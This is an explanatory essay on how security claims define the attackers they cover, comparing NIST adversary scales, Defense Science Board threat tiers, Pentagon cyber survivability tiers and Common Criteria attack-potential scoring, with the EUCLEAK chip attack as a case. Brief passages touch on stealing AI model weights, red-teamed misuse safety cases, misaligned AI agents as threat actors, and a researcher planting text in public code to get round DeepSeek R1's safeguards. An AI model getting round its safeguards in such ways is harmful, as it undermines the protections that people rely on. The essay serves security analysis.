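# Naming the attackers a security claim covers: capability tiers and identity labels

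## How a security claim names the attackers it covers

A security claim is a statement that a system stays protected when attacked, and it is incomplete without some description of the attacker. A door lock that stops a passer-by will not stop a locksmith, but few people would call the lock defective for that reason, because the maker never promised to keep locksmiths out.

Here, "threat actor", "attacker" and "adversary" all mean a person, group, institution or program that may try to defeat a protection. Some claims describe attackers with an identity label, such as "state actor", "terrorist" or "criminal", which identifies them without specifying what they can do. Others use a capability tier, a rank in an ordered scheme that sorts attackers by skill, people, money, time, access or tools. The US Defense Science Board created a six-tier scheme, and the research organisation RAND created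 a five-level one for the theft of AI models. A claim can also use either kind of description in an exclusion, which states that the claim does not cover a given class of attacker.

Whether a flaw makes a security claim false depends on which attackers the claim covers. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines a "residual vulnerability" as a weakness that nobody can exploit in the product's expected surroundings, but that an attacker with more "attack potential" than the evaluation anticipates could use. Attack potential is the standard's measure of the effort an attack takes. A product can pass the evaluation with a residual vulnerability.

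When the stakes are high, engineers put the claim inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which allows two kinds of argument against misuse. An "inability" case is based on tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a "red teamed" case, the developer grants that the model has the capability and argues from how hard hired testers found it to get past the safeguards.

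Security claims often rest on assumptions about attackers that nobody checks. Under the Common Criteria, the list of threats a product must counter is "axiomatic", meaning that the evaluation does not cover how the list was derived. Assumptions about the product's surroundings are treated similarly. For example, the standard describes a requirement that the surroundings ensure administrators do not behave maliciously. A buyer may support this with penalties in staff contracts, but the evaluators take it as given. The requirement implicitly excludes the malicious insider, an attacker who already has legitimate access.

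### Stealing a model and misusing it

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large collection of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A developer may claim that nobody can steal the weights, and may separately claim that nobody can use the running service to do serious harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the defences for each claim. Security mitigations aim to stop bad actors from stealing the system, while deployment mitigations aim to stop them from reaching dangerous capabilities through the intended interface, for instance by training the model to refuse, monitoring use and admitting only vetted users.

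Thieves and misusers also need different things. A thief has to break into a company's network or already have access to it. A misuser needs an account, some skill at getting past the model's refusals, and the means to turn its answers into harm. A lone chemist might have little chance of stealing the model but still be dangerous as a user.

The misuse claim also depends on the theft claim. Monitoring and account bans work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls, so an argument based on them covers only people who don't have the weights. If the theft claim excludes intelligence services, the misuse claim doesn't cover an intelligence service that steals the weights.

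*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes the theft of a model's weights, which is a loss of confidentiality, from secret tampering with the model, which is a loss of integrity. It names its main threat actors mostly by identity: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. But the paper opens with a real attack by someone outside these four groups, a single security researcher who planted text in public code repositories, giving users a way around DeepSeek R1's safeguards.

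### What goes into a description of an attacker

The Common Criteria define a "threat agent" broadly, as an entity that could act against a protected asset, including hackers, computer processes and accidents. The definition becomes useful once an author specifies the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, as the standard suggests. One of the standard's examples is a hacker "with substantial expertise, standard equipment, and being paid to do so" who remotely copies confidential files from a company network.

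"Resources" covers several things that do not always go together. The number of people limits how many lines of attack can run at once. Money pays for people, equipment and sometimes bribes. Time is harder to buy, and an attacker who can wait two years may get a job at the target. Tools and infrastructure include the servers used in an attack and any stock of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet found or fixed. Skill is separate from all of these and determines whether an attacker can find a new flaw or must download somebody else's program.

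Access is the attacker's starting position. The D3FEND catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists attackers named largely by position, such as remote, local, physical, supply chain and trusted administrator. Intent is what the attacker wants and what it would rather avoid. Identity matters to a defender mainly as a clue to the attacker's other attributes.

The other reference text is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2012. It defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government" that conducts or intends to conduct harmful activities. The guide first sorts adversaries by type: individuals (including outsiders, insiders and privileged insiders), groups, organisations such as competitors or suppliers, and nation-states. Type is only a label and can't be scored.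 Assessors score capability, intent and targeting, each on a five-step scale, summarised below.

| Level and score | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (96–100) | Very sophisticated expertise, ample resources; continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core mission; hides its methods only as far as the goal requires | Studies one organisation persistently, down to particular employees, suppliers and partners |
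| High (80–95) | Sophisticated expertise, significant resources; several coordinated attacks | Wants to impede critical parts of a mission, now or later; very anxious to stay hidden | Studies one organisation persistently, including staff in key positions |
| Moderate (21–79) | Moderate expertise and resources; several successful attacks | Wants specific sensitive information or a foothold; tries to stay hidden | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
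| Low (5–20) | Limited expertise and resources; one successful attack | Wants sensitive information or disruption; careless of detection | Picks a class of targets and takes what opportunity offers |
| Very low (0–4) | Very limited expertise and resources; one successful attack | Wants to disrupt or deface; careless of detection | May have no particular target |

The scheme's best feature is that it keeps the three scales separate. For a small bakery, a foreign intelligence service might score very high on capability but very low on targeting, and NIST prescribes no formula for merging the scores. The scheme's weakness is its imprecise adjectives. "Moderate" covers more than half of the hundred points, and no sum of money or number of people separates "limited" resources from "very limited" ones, though NIST expects organisations to adapt the scales to their own conditions. Capability also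 still combines expertise, resources and opportunity in one score. MITRE's Cyber Prep method, which uses the same three headings, adds knowledge to that list.

NIST's template for listing adversaries has a column headed "In Scope", where the assessor enters yes or no, so exclusions are easy to find. NIST's guide also lets organisations exclude an attack on grounds of capability, if they have identified no adversary able to carry it out.

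### Four ways to write the same claim

Suppose that a company keeps the weights of its best model in one encrypted file and wants to claim that the file is safe from theft. (The company and its claims are invented.)

A security claim could name the attackers by identity: *The file is safe from criminals and terrorists; this claim does not cover state actors.* An auditor would find this hard to test, because the testers she can hire are neither criminals nor terrorists. She would have to guess what criminals are able to do and then test her guess. If the file is stolen, the company can answer that a state must have taken it, and the argument becomes about who the thief was instead of how good the defences were.

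A security claim is more useful when it ranks the attackers on a scale, as in "The file is safe from adversaries of up to Moderate capability on NIST's scale." The reader can then pick testers to match the rank and compare the result with another company's claim at the same rank. How well this works depends on how the rank is defined. Two auditors who read NIST's phrase "moderate resources" in good faith might hire different testers, one a pair of students and the other a team of twelve. RAND's levels come with headcounts and budgets, which leave less room for such differences.

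The third version lists attributes: *The file is safe from ten professional intruders with one million dollars and six months, who have no inside access and no zero-days.* An auditor could test this claim almost directly by hiring ten such people and giving them the budget and the time. But the test is expensive, and one failed attempt by one team is weak evidence about every team of that size. Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty with misuse, where a real bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers do. They compensate by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. A list of attributes also doesn't settle whether the file is safe from similar attackers, such as three intruders with three years, who might do better than ten with six months.

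Last, the company could name the attacks themselves: *The file is safe against phishing for staff passwords, against software flaws published more than thirty days ago, and against theft of a disk.* The auditor can try each item and record a pass or a fail, whoever might be behind the attack. But the claim gives no assurance about attacks that aren't on the list, and attackers adapt to defences. NIST calls this "threat shifting": an adversary who meets a safeguard may wait, choose another target, add resources or change its method. A change of method can take an attacker outside this fourth claim, and added resources can take it outside the second or third. The first claim would still cover a criminal gang that had tripled its budget, even if the defences had not kept up.

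Authors can combine the forms. Intel's *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (2007) contains 22 standard attackers, from industrial spies to untrained employees, and defines each by the same eight attributes. Each name is shorthand for a description that readers can look up. Readers can misunderstand a name when people use it without its description or change the description without changing the name.

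### "Advanced persistent threat"

The best-known case of this is "advanced persistent threat", or APT. TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010), a post on security analyst Richard Bejtlich's blog, credits the US Air Force with inventing the term around 2006. Bejtlich's *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* (2020) quotes Rattray, a retired Air Force colonel, who dated his coinage of the term to 2007. Both accounts trace the term to the Air Force, but the exact year is uncertain.

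They also broadly agree on the term's purpose. According to The CyberWire's *APT (noun)*, the military had traced a series of intrusions to the Chinese government and filed them under a classified code name, TITAN RAIN. Officials who needed to warn private companies wanted a phrase they could use with people who lacked security clearances, and Rattray supplied one. Bejtlich put it more bluntly in PortSwigger's *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of ‘network resident threats’*: "The original APT was China." The phrase describes capability and conduct, but the people who first used it meant a country.

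For some years the security firm Mandiant used "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to name particular attackers. *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* quotes the firm's 2011 definition, "a specific group of threat actors" that had been targeting the US government, defence contractors and other industries. NIST's 2012 guide instead defines an APT as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that uses several routes of attack to establish itself in an organisation's systems. The definition does not mention states. NIST's current *Glossary* still defines an APT by its conduct, as an adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, adapts to the defenders' resistance, and is determined to keep up the interaction it needs. The *Glossary* warns readers not to take its entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions.

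Trade writing has begun to tie the term "APT" to the attacker's identity again. I-Connect007's *NIST Offers Tools to Help Defend Against State-Sponsored Hackers* uses "state-sponsored hackers" and "APT" for the same people. TechTarget's *What is an advanced persistent threat (APT)?* instead defines an APT as a prolonged and targeted attack, rather than an attacker. A diary entry from SANS, a security training organisation, objects to that usage and complains that vendors and the media have turned the term into a "marketing buzzword". In the PortSwigger interview, Bejtlich suggests the term "network resident threat" for any attacker who uses the network and stays for a while, whether a criminal, a state-sponsored team or an individual.

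The ambiguity matters when the term appears in an exclusion. If the invented company writes that its claim "does not cover advanced persistent threats", a rich criminal gang that spends a year inside the network is excluded under NIST's definition, but not if the term means only state attackers. A government unit that sends one clumsy phishing email and gives up is excluded only under the second definition. After a theft, the company could choose whichever definition suited it.

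## The Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranks cyber attackers in six tiers. The Board is a federal committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and its opinions are not necessarily the Pentagon's. In May 2011, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn asked the Board how to measure and improve the resilience of military systems under cyber attack. A 24-member task force co-chaired by James Gosler and Lewis Von Thaer studied the question for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings.

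The members found no metric in business, academia or government that could directly determine or predict how secure a system was. They did rank attackers by skill and breadth of resources, and they matched a strategy to each part of the ranking.

### Six tiers in three pairs

Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit flaws that are already public. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new flaws. Those in Tiers V and VI can create flaws, even in a well-protected system, for instance by getting an altered chip installed before delivery. The table summarizes the definitions and the Board's comments on them.

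| Tier | Attackers | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| I | "Script kiddies", who want to brag as much as to do damage | Use code, delivery methods and attack plans that others developed |
| II | More experienced attackers with a specific aim, such as stealing financial data | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | Thieves of personal and corporate data, who sell it to "other criminal elements" | Discover and use unknown malicious code; install rootkits, which tamper with the operating system's own workings |
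| IV | Criminal or state actors: organised, well-funded professionals | Work in teams to discover new flaws and develop ways to exploit them |
| V | State actors | Influence commercial products during design, manufacture or supply, so as to exploit them later |
| VI | States | Combine cyber attack with all their military and intelligence capabilities, including spies, bribery and blackmail, and do so at scale |

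Tier II is grouped differently in two parts of the report. The chapter that defines the threat puts Tier II attackers with the people who discover new flaws, because they write their own tools. The executive summary puts them with the script kiddies, because the flaws they use are public. The summary's grouping is more useful to a defender, since patching a public flaw stops home-made tools as well as downloaded ones.

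The Board drew the tiers as a pyramid and assigned each the nominal investment an attacker needs to operate at that level. The pyramid narrows because fewer attackers can operate at each higher tier. The task force described the top as requiring billions of dollars and years of work. At the bottom, attack toolkits sold for $40 to $4,000 on web forums and the black market, and they let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the target had not fixed. These figures measure the cost of building a capability, and an attacker who buys or copies someone else's work pays much less. The task force acknowledged that low-tier actors can use some very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed.

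### From phishing to doctored typewriters

The task force illustrated the tiers with attacks rather than attackers. Its Tier I example is phishing, in which an unknown sender emails malicious code. Its Tier II example is spear-phishing, in which the email seems to come from somebody the victim knows, and the best versions impersonate a boss or close friend. It rated Flame, a computer virus that had recently been discovered, as Tier IV because software that complex had most likely needed a well-funded professional team. It gave the same rating, also based on the complexity of the code, to software that breached classified Pentagon networks in 2008 through an infected flash drive.

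For the top two tiers, the Board used an example from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen doctored IBM Selectric typewriters reached the US Embassy in Moscow and the US Mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a bar inside each machine with an identical-looking one that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The device sent its signals in short bursts to defeat American detection equipment and used parts of the typewriter as its antenna. Soviet agents installed the devices at customs checkpoints, where they had free access to the machines.

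The Americans discovered the operation, which they code-named GUNMAN, only because a friendly intelligence service that had faced a similar attack tipped them off. The search still took months. About 25 engineers from the National Security Agency (NSA) worked six days a week with X-ray equipment. When they found something odd, they first debated whether the Soviets had put it there or IBM had added memory circuits.

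The task force thought a modern version of GUNMAN was "very feasible". An attacker could replace the silicon inside a chip's packaging with a subversive version that passes every test, then fails or leaks data when the aircraft carrying it reaches certain coordinates or a certain speed.

The Defense Science Board also reported that the Pentagon's red teams of testers "invariably" got into its networks using the much weaker methods of Tiers I and II. In exercises, small teams with little time caused so much disruption that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyber attack. The task force reasoned that a sophisticated adversary could do even more. Military testers are presumably more capable than script kiddies, so a tier can describe the tools in an attack without describing the people who use them.

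### What the tiers were for

The Pentagon needed a different remedy for each pair of tiers. Properly executed defences can stop Tiers I and II. Closing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV, because these attackers find flaws nobody has closed. The task force therefore called for additional measures such as consequence management, limiting the damage and recovering after an attack succeeds. It judged full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible and wanted the Pentagon to rely partly on deterrence, the threat of retaliation.

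The task force did not require most military systems to withstand a Tier V or VI attack, because it considered protecting all of them to that standard "neither feasible nor affordable". The exceptions were the nuclear forces, their command systems and a small set of conventional weapons that could survive such an attack and strike back. The task force imagined setting aside perhaps 20 aircraft, designated by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds. It estimated that protecting the nuclear and conventional forces would cost more than $500 million a year for three to five years, and that better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million a year.

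### Where skill gives way to statehood

Tiers I and II are defined by skill, and anyone could belong to them. Tier III adds a motive, selling stolen data, and the phrase "other criminal elements" implies that its members are criminals. Tier IV includes both criminals and states. Only states can belong to Tiers V and VI, so the top two tiers of the capability scale are also identity labels.

The task force may have included states in its definitions of Tiers V and VI because it believed that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had those capabilities. But when a tier's definition includes who currently has the capability, some attackers don't fit any tier. A company that secretly built weaknesses into the chips it sold, for its own profit, would be doing what defines Tier V without being a state. A malicious insider acting alone doesn't fit any of the six tiers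 either.

The task force also noted that criminals routinely fit cash machines with altered card readers to steal customers' data. This matches its general description of a Tier V–VI threat, modified hardware that somebody inserts into a target system, but the definitions of those tiers require a state. Although a fake card reader is crude compared with the Soviet implant, excluding it for that reason would make technical sophistication the test for the top tiers, and the definitions don't require any particular level of it.

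### Three caveats

The Defense Science Board added three comments about the stronger attackers, and each gives a reason why an attacker's tier is harder to infer from what a defender sees.

Strong attackers use the lowest-level method that will do the job, to hide among ordinary attacks and save their best techniques, which lose value once exposed. A phishing email therefore shows only that the sender is at least Tier I. Defences that meet a claim such as "secure against Tier II" also help against states, because they frustrate a state's first attempts and push it towards methods that cost more and risk exposure. But excluding Tier V from a claim is ambiguous, because the exclusion could cover Tier V attackers or only Tier V methods. Excluding the attackers would excuse a failure in which a Tier V state got in with a phishing email that an unskilled attacker could have sent, whereas excluding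 the methods would not.

States may also use non-state groups as proxies, which can give a middle-tier organisation higher-tier capabilities. The task force thought this especially likely in countries that separate the state from commercial life less strictly than the United States does, and it accepted that proxies blur its distinctions. The skill-based part of the ranking still works reasonably well, because a gang that receives better tools can be placed in a higher tier. But choosing between Tiers IV and V requires deciding whether a gang that uses a government's tools counts as the government, and that may depend on contracts and conversations that the victim never sees.

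The task force conceded that almost any target might fall to Tier VI methods given enough time, but such operations are slow and expensive. A Tier VI actor differs from a Tier V actor in having the funding, people and equipment to run many of them at once. That distinction matters to the Pentagon, which has thousands of targets to protect and could lose a war if enough of them failed together. It matters much less to the owner of one valuable system, who is equally badly off whether the intruder is running one operation or fifty. The boundary is also hard to apply. The task force placed GUNMAN at "Tier V–VI" in the text and at Tier VI in a caption. Its doctored hardware fits Tier V, and its use of border officials' access fits Tier VI.

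### Why deterrence needs an identity

Despite these difficulties, the task force needed more than capability in one place, its argument about deterrence. It expected deterrence to remain viable "only because" the attackers who pose Tier V and VI threats are "limited to a few state actors who have much to hold at risk". It added the condition that the United States be confident it could work out who was behind an attack large enough to threaten the country's existence.

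A threat of retaliation works only if it is addressed to someone with cities, armed forces or an economy to lose. If a private group acquired the same skills, money and patience as a Tier V state, their technical descriptions would be identical and stopping them would require the same defences, but the threat of retaliation could fail against the group. The label "state" therefore adds information that headcount and budget don't provide.

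The task force also wrote that some adversaries "will not be deterred", naming terrorist organisations and lone wolves, and that the Pentagon must therefore defend against them. It treated them as low- and mid-tier threats, so the strategy has no good answer to an attacker who has top-tier capability and cannot be deterred. It assumes that no such attacker exists, and somebody would have to keep checking that, because tools spread and proxies acquire them.

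Deterrence is also much less convincing against spying than against destruction. The task force wrote that adversaries had infiltrated American systems for years and were "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". The Soviet Union bugged American typewriters even though the United States could have destroyed it with nuclear weapons. The condition about attribution refers to an "existential" attack, one that could make the government lose control of the country. So an organisation could not use this argument to justify leaving Tier V and VI attackers out of a claim about stolen secrets.

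A later Defense Science Board group, with Gosler again as a co-chair, spent two years studying how to deter the full range of cyber attacks as well as "costly cyber intrusions." Its report, *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence*, warned that the threat to critical infrastructure was outpacing efforts to reduce its vulnerabilities.

### Threat tiers in weapons requirements

The Pentagon also uses threat tiers to decide how much protection a new weapon needs. Testers kept finding the same serious flaws in almost every system, so in 2015 Pentagon leaders told the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, to improve the cybersecurity requirements for weapons. The Joint Staff responded with the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, a review of whether a planned system's requirements would let it keep working under cyber attack. The Joint Staff had reviewed more than 340 requirements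 documents by the time it published its *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022).

Officials choose an "adversary threat tier" for each system, an estimate of the most likely and greatest threat where the system will operate. The 2022 guide increased the number of tiers to five. These tiers come from different sources than the Board's six. In his slides, Joint Staff analyst Steve Pitcher credits them to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and to public warnings that US security agencies issued in 2021. Pitcher (2023) described them in *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* as follows.

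| Tier | Named examples | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Extreme | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (APT-29) | Stealthy intrusion with custom tools; proven attacks on cloud services and supply chains, such as SolarWinds |
| 4, Advanced | Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU (APT-28); China's APT-41 | Complex, long-term operations that combine several intelligence sources |
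| 3, Moderate | None; "nation-state level" | Custom malware, and access to some tools from the two tiers above |
| 2, Limited | None | Public and customised tools, against both known and unknown flaws |
| 1, Nascent | None | Little or no organised capability; exploits known flaws |

The two schemes number their tiers differently. Attackers who exploit unknown flaws first appear at Tier III on the Board's scale and at tier 2 on the Joint Staff's, so "secure against tier 2" would be a stronger claim under the Joint Staff's newer scheme. The Joint Staff also puts "nation-state level" in the middle of its scale, which leaves room to distinguish weaker states from stronger ones.

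The newer tiers name particular organisations. "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink," Pitcher says in SIGNAL's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*. The organisations could be named after the 2021 warnings identified the SVR, the GRU and Chinese groups and described their methods and some countermeasures. A designer can look up what the SVR does and build against it, which helps more than the word "extreme". But the top tiers partly describe the recent habits of two or three organisations, and those habits change. The Joint Staff tells readers that the nation listed is "just one example" of a capability level and that they should ask their intelligence representative about the adversaries they expect.

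The threat tier is then one of four ratings that produce a risk category from 0 to 5. The other three cover the system's mission, how far it depends on computers and networks, and how much harm its loss would do. Pitcher let officials set the category by a scoring rule or by expert judgment, and advised them to "scrutinize, but don't agonize". In his worked example the rule gives a 4, while experts might settle on a 3 or a 4. Category 5 has the same requirements as category 4, except that the programme must also periodically ask for threat information and advice specific to the strongest adversaries.

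The tiers remain in use, although the requirements system that contained the endorsement has been replaced. Bertuca (2025), in *Pentagon kills JCIDS in sweeping reform*, reported that the Pentagon was scrapping the system, and according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, its replacement took effect on 15 January 2026. Coen and Benn (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition*, still treat the threat tier as an input to the risk category. They describe a Marine Corps platform with a risk category of 3, for which the programme selected seven of the Joint Staff's ten survivability attributes, which are broad goals such as controlling access and recovering lost functions.

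Coen and Benn had found that programmes often listed these attributes without turning them into testable requirements, so they helped write a guidebook of specifications. These specifications mostly leave out the attacker. One sample requires a system to shed its non-critical functions within five seconds of detecting an overload or a verified cyberattack, whoever launched it.

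## How the Common Criteria rate attacks by the effort they take

The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into tiers, whereas evaluators using the Common Criteria estimate how much effort an attack takes and express it in points.

A company that wants a certificate writes a "security target", which lists the threats its product must counter and the functions that counter them. An independent laboratory then studies the design, tests the product and tries to break it. A certification body, often a government agency, oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. The company chooses how hard the laboratory must look for weaknesses, on a scale from VAN.1 to VAN.5 (VAN is short for vulnerability analysis). At the two lowest levels, evaluators need to know the flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From VAN.3 upwards, they must also search conference papers and university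 theses.

### Five factors and a sum

The scoring rules are in an annex to the Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' handbook, also published as the standard ISO/IEC 18045. For each attack, the evaluator picks one entry per factor and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
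| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, so the attack fails |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. Restricted knowledge is information the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is information only a few individuals have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples they need. "Easy" means less than a day and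 fewer than ten samples, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred samples. If a key changes every week and an attacker needs two weeks to recover it, there is no window of opportunity.

The table has no entry for the number of attackers. A group of proficient people still scores 3, and "multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs experts in different fields, such as chip manipulation and cryptography. Money affects the rating only through what the attackers buy with it.

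The handbook discusses motivation at length but assigns it no points either. A determined attacker will probably acquire more skill and better equipment, but evaluators can rarely estimate the probability of an attack from the attacker's determination, and the value of an asset is subjective. The developer is supposed to consider motivation earlier, when deciding how much expertise and equipment the product must withstand.

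The total puts the attack in a band. The band names are easy to misread, because if an attack of "High" potential breaks a product, the product resists only attackers of "Moderate" potential. The last column gives the separate bands for smart cards. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compares these with the general bands in slides for its attack experts.

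| Score of a successful attack | Potential the attack requires | Attackers the product still resists | Highest claim that survives | Equivalent smart card score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None | 0–15 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | VAN.2 | 16–20 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3 | 21–24 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | VAN.4 | 25–30 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | VAN.5 | 31 or more |

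A product fails its claim if one attack succeeds, however many others it withstood. For example, a product that claims VAN.5 fails if an evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack.

The handbook's example is a terminal protected by a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 4567. In the worst case the user chooses four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the fourteen runs. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six failures but resets its count after five minutes, so the attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it and will get in after about 42 hours on average. A layman with standard equipment could do it.

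The handbook gives this attack a total of 1 and places it below Basic. By its own table, the total seems to be 2, with one point for time and one for easy access, and the Basic band starts at zero. The verdict is the same either way, since any total under 10 defeats every claim. The handbook also says that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

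### Scoring an attack on a smart card

Evaluators of smart cards in the European Union's certification scheme use a different table, from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They score each attack in two phases and add the results. Identification means devising the attack and proving that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and is scored as if a different person did this by following the first attacker's instructions. The number of cards the attacker must obtain replaces the window of opportunity, and a sixth factor covers special test samples, such as cards with some protections switched off.

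Suppose an attacker wants to extract the secret key from a travel card by measuring the card's power consumption while it computes. She is an expert, and she spends six weeks developing the attack. She uses up 20 cards and relies on a data sheet that the manufacturer gives only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Her best oscilloscope cost €30,000, which makes it specialised equipment under ENISA's price guide (€10,000 to €200,000). She then writes instructions that let a proficient accomplice with similar equipment extract the key from any other card in three days.

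| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month: 5 | Under one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Already in the instructions: 0 |
| Cards needed | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | None: 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

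The attack scores 26. The card therefore resists attackers of Moderate potential, and it could pass at VAN.4 but not at VAN.5.

If somebody posts the data sheet on the internet, knowledge of the product becomes public, the total drops to 24, and the card resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers. The card would fail a new evaluation at VAN.4, although neither the card nor the attacker's skill and equipment has changed. Raising the score is harder. If the manufacturer redesigned the original card so that each copy took over a month to break, exploitation time would score 8 instead of 4, and the total would be 30, one point short of High.

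Some entries in an evaluation are estimates. ENISA's guidance allows about three person-months for testing a new chip at VAN.5, and an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product. If an attack would take longer, the laboratory extrapolates from partial results. The developer can challenge the score, and if the developer and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

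ENISA's document also sets a limit on how many cards an attacker could plausibly obtain. If the manufacturer plans to make *n* cards, developing an attack becomes "not practical" once it needs 2,000 cards or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is smaller. For a production run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025 cards. An attack that reaches the limit counts as High, whatever its other scores.

### A claim about effort, whoever makes it

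Neither table mentions states, criminals or terrorists. A VAN.5 certificate for a smart card covers a 28-point attack by an intelligence service but not a 33-point attack by a doctoral student. An evaluator can test such a claim by putting in the effort herself, or enough of it to estimate the rest.

The same approach covers the kind of attack that the Defense Science Board reserved for states, such as the Soviet operation that tampered with American typewriters on their way to the embassy. Under the Common Criteria, secure delivery procedures have to protect a product from being substituted during delivery, no matter who wants to make the swap.

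An attacker's position still matters, through the knowledge factor. ENISA's table gives an attack 6 points in the identification phase if it requires "critical" information, which the manufacturer confines to staff who need to know it. Those points represent the effort an outsider would need to get the information, perhaps by bribing an employee or stealing documents. A score of 31 therefore overstates the difficulty for an employee who already has it. Certification bodies respond by requiring audits of the sites where the information is kept, but the attack would still take several points less effort for a malicious member of the design team than for an outsider.

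Adding the factors together also hides differences between attacks. On the general table, a layman who needs more than six months and nothing else scores 19. So does a team of experts from several fields who break a product in one day, using sensitive information (7 points) and a moderate window of opportunity (4 points). Both attacks are rated Moderate, but they call for different defences. An alarm that detects repeated attempts might stop the layman but would do little against a team that finishes in a day. The handbook partly remedies this by letting a security target specify individual factors instead of a band, for instance by assuming that attackers are experts with specialised equipment.

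### EUCLEAK and fourteen years of certificates

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small security laboratory, published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips made by the German company Infineon. One of these chips is inside the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to prove their identity when they log in. According to GCVE's public vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7.0 and may affect other products that use the same Infineon software library.

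A YubiKey identifies itself by signing a message with a secret key, *d*. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number *k* and computes *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) modulo a fixed prime, where *h* is a digest of the message and *r* is calculated from *k*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone may see. But *k* must stay secret, because an attacker who learns it for a single signature can calculate the key as *d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*. The time Infineon's library took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied with the secret values involved, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation.

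By Roche's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at VAN.4 or VAN.5. His equipment cost about $11,000, close to the upper price limit for standard equipment in ENISA's guide. He had to open the YubiKey's case but needed only a few minutes of measurements, and the computer analysis took about a day.

An unofficial score on ENISA's current table suggests that the attack contradicted the certificates at VAN.5. If identification took an expert more than four months and specialised equipment, it scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. Roche studied the library on a programmable card from another company, Feitian, which contained a similar chip. ENISA's document calls this a "sibling product" and would probably add 2 points, because nobody had publicly shown that the card could stand in for the target. Exploitation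 by a proficient person with specialised equipment in under a week adds 10, for a total of 26, which is compatible with VAN.4 but below the 31 that VAN.5 requires.

The result depends on how one rates expertise. ENISA lists side-channel analysis, the study of physical leaks such as these emissions, as a separate field from cryptography. An evaluator who required "multiple experts" in both phases would reach 32, and the VAN.5 claim would hold. The lower score is more plausible, since the person repeating the attack has instructions to follow, and requiring multiple experts for identification alone gives only 28. Anyone repeating EUCLEAK now can start from Roche's paper. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

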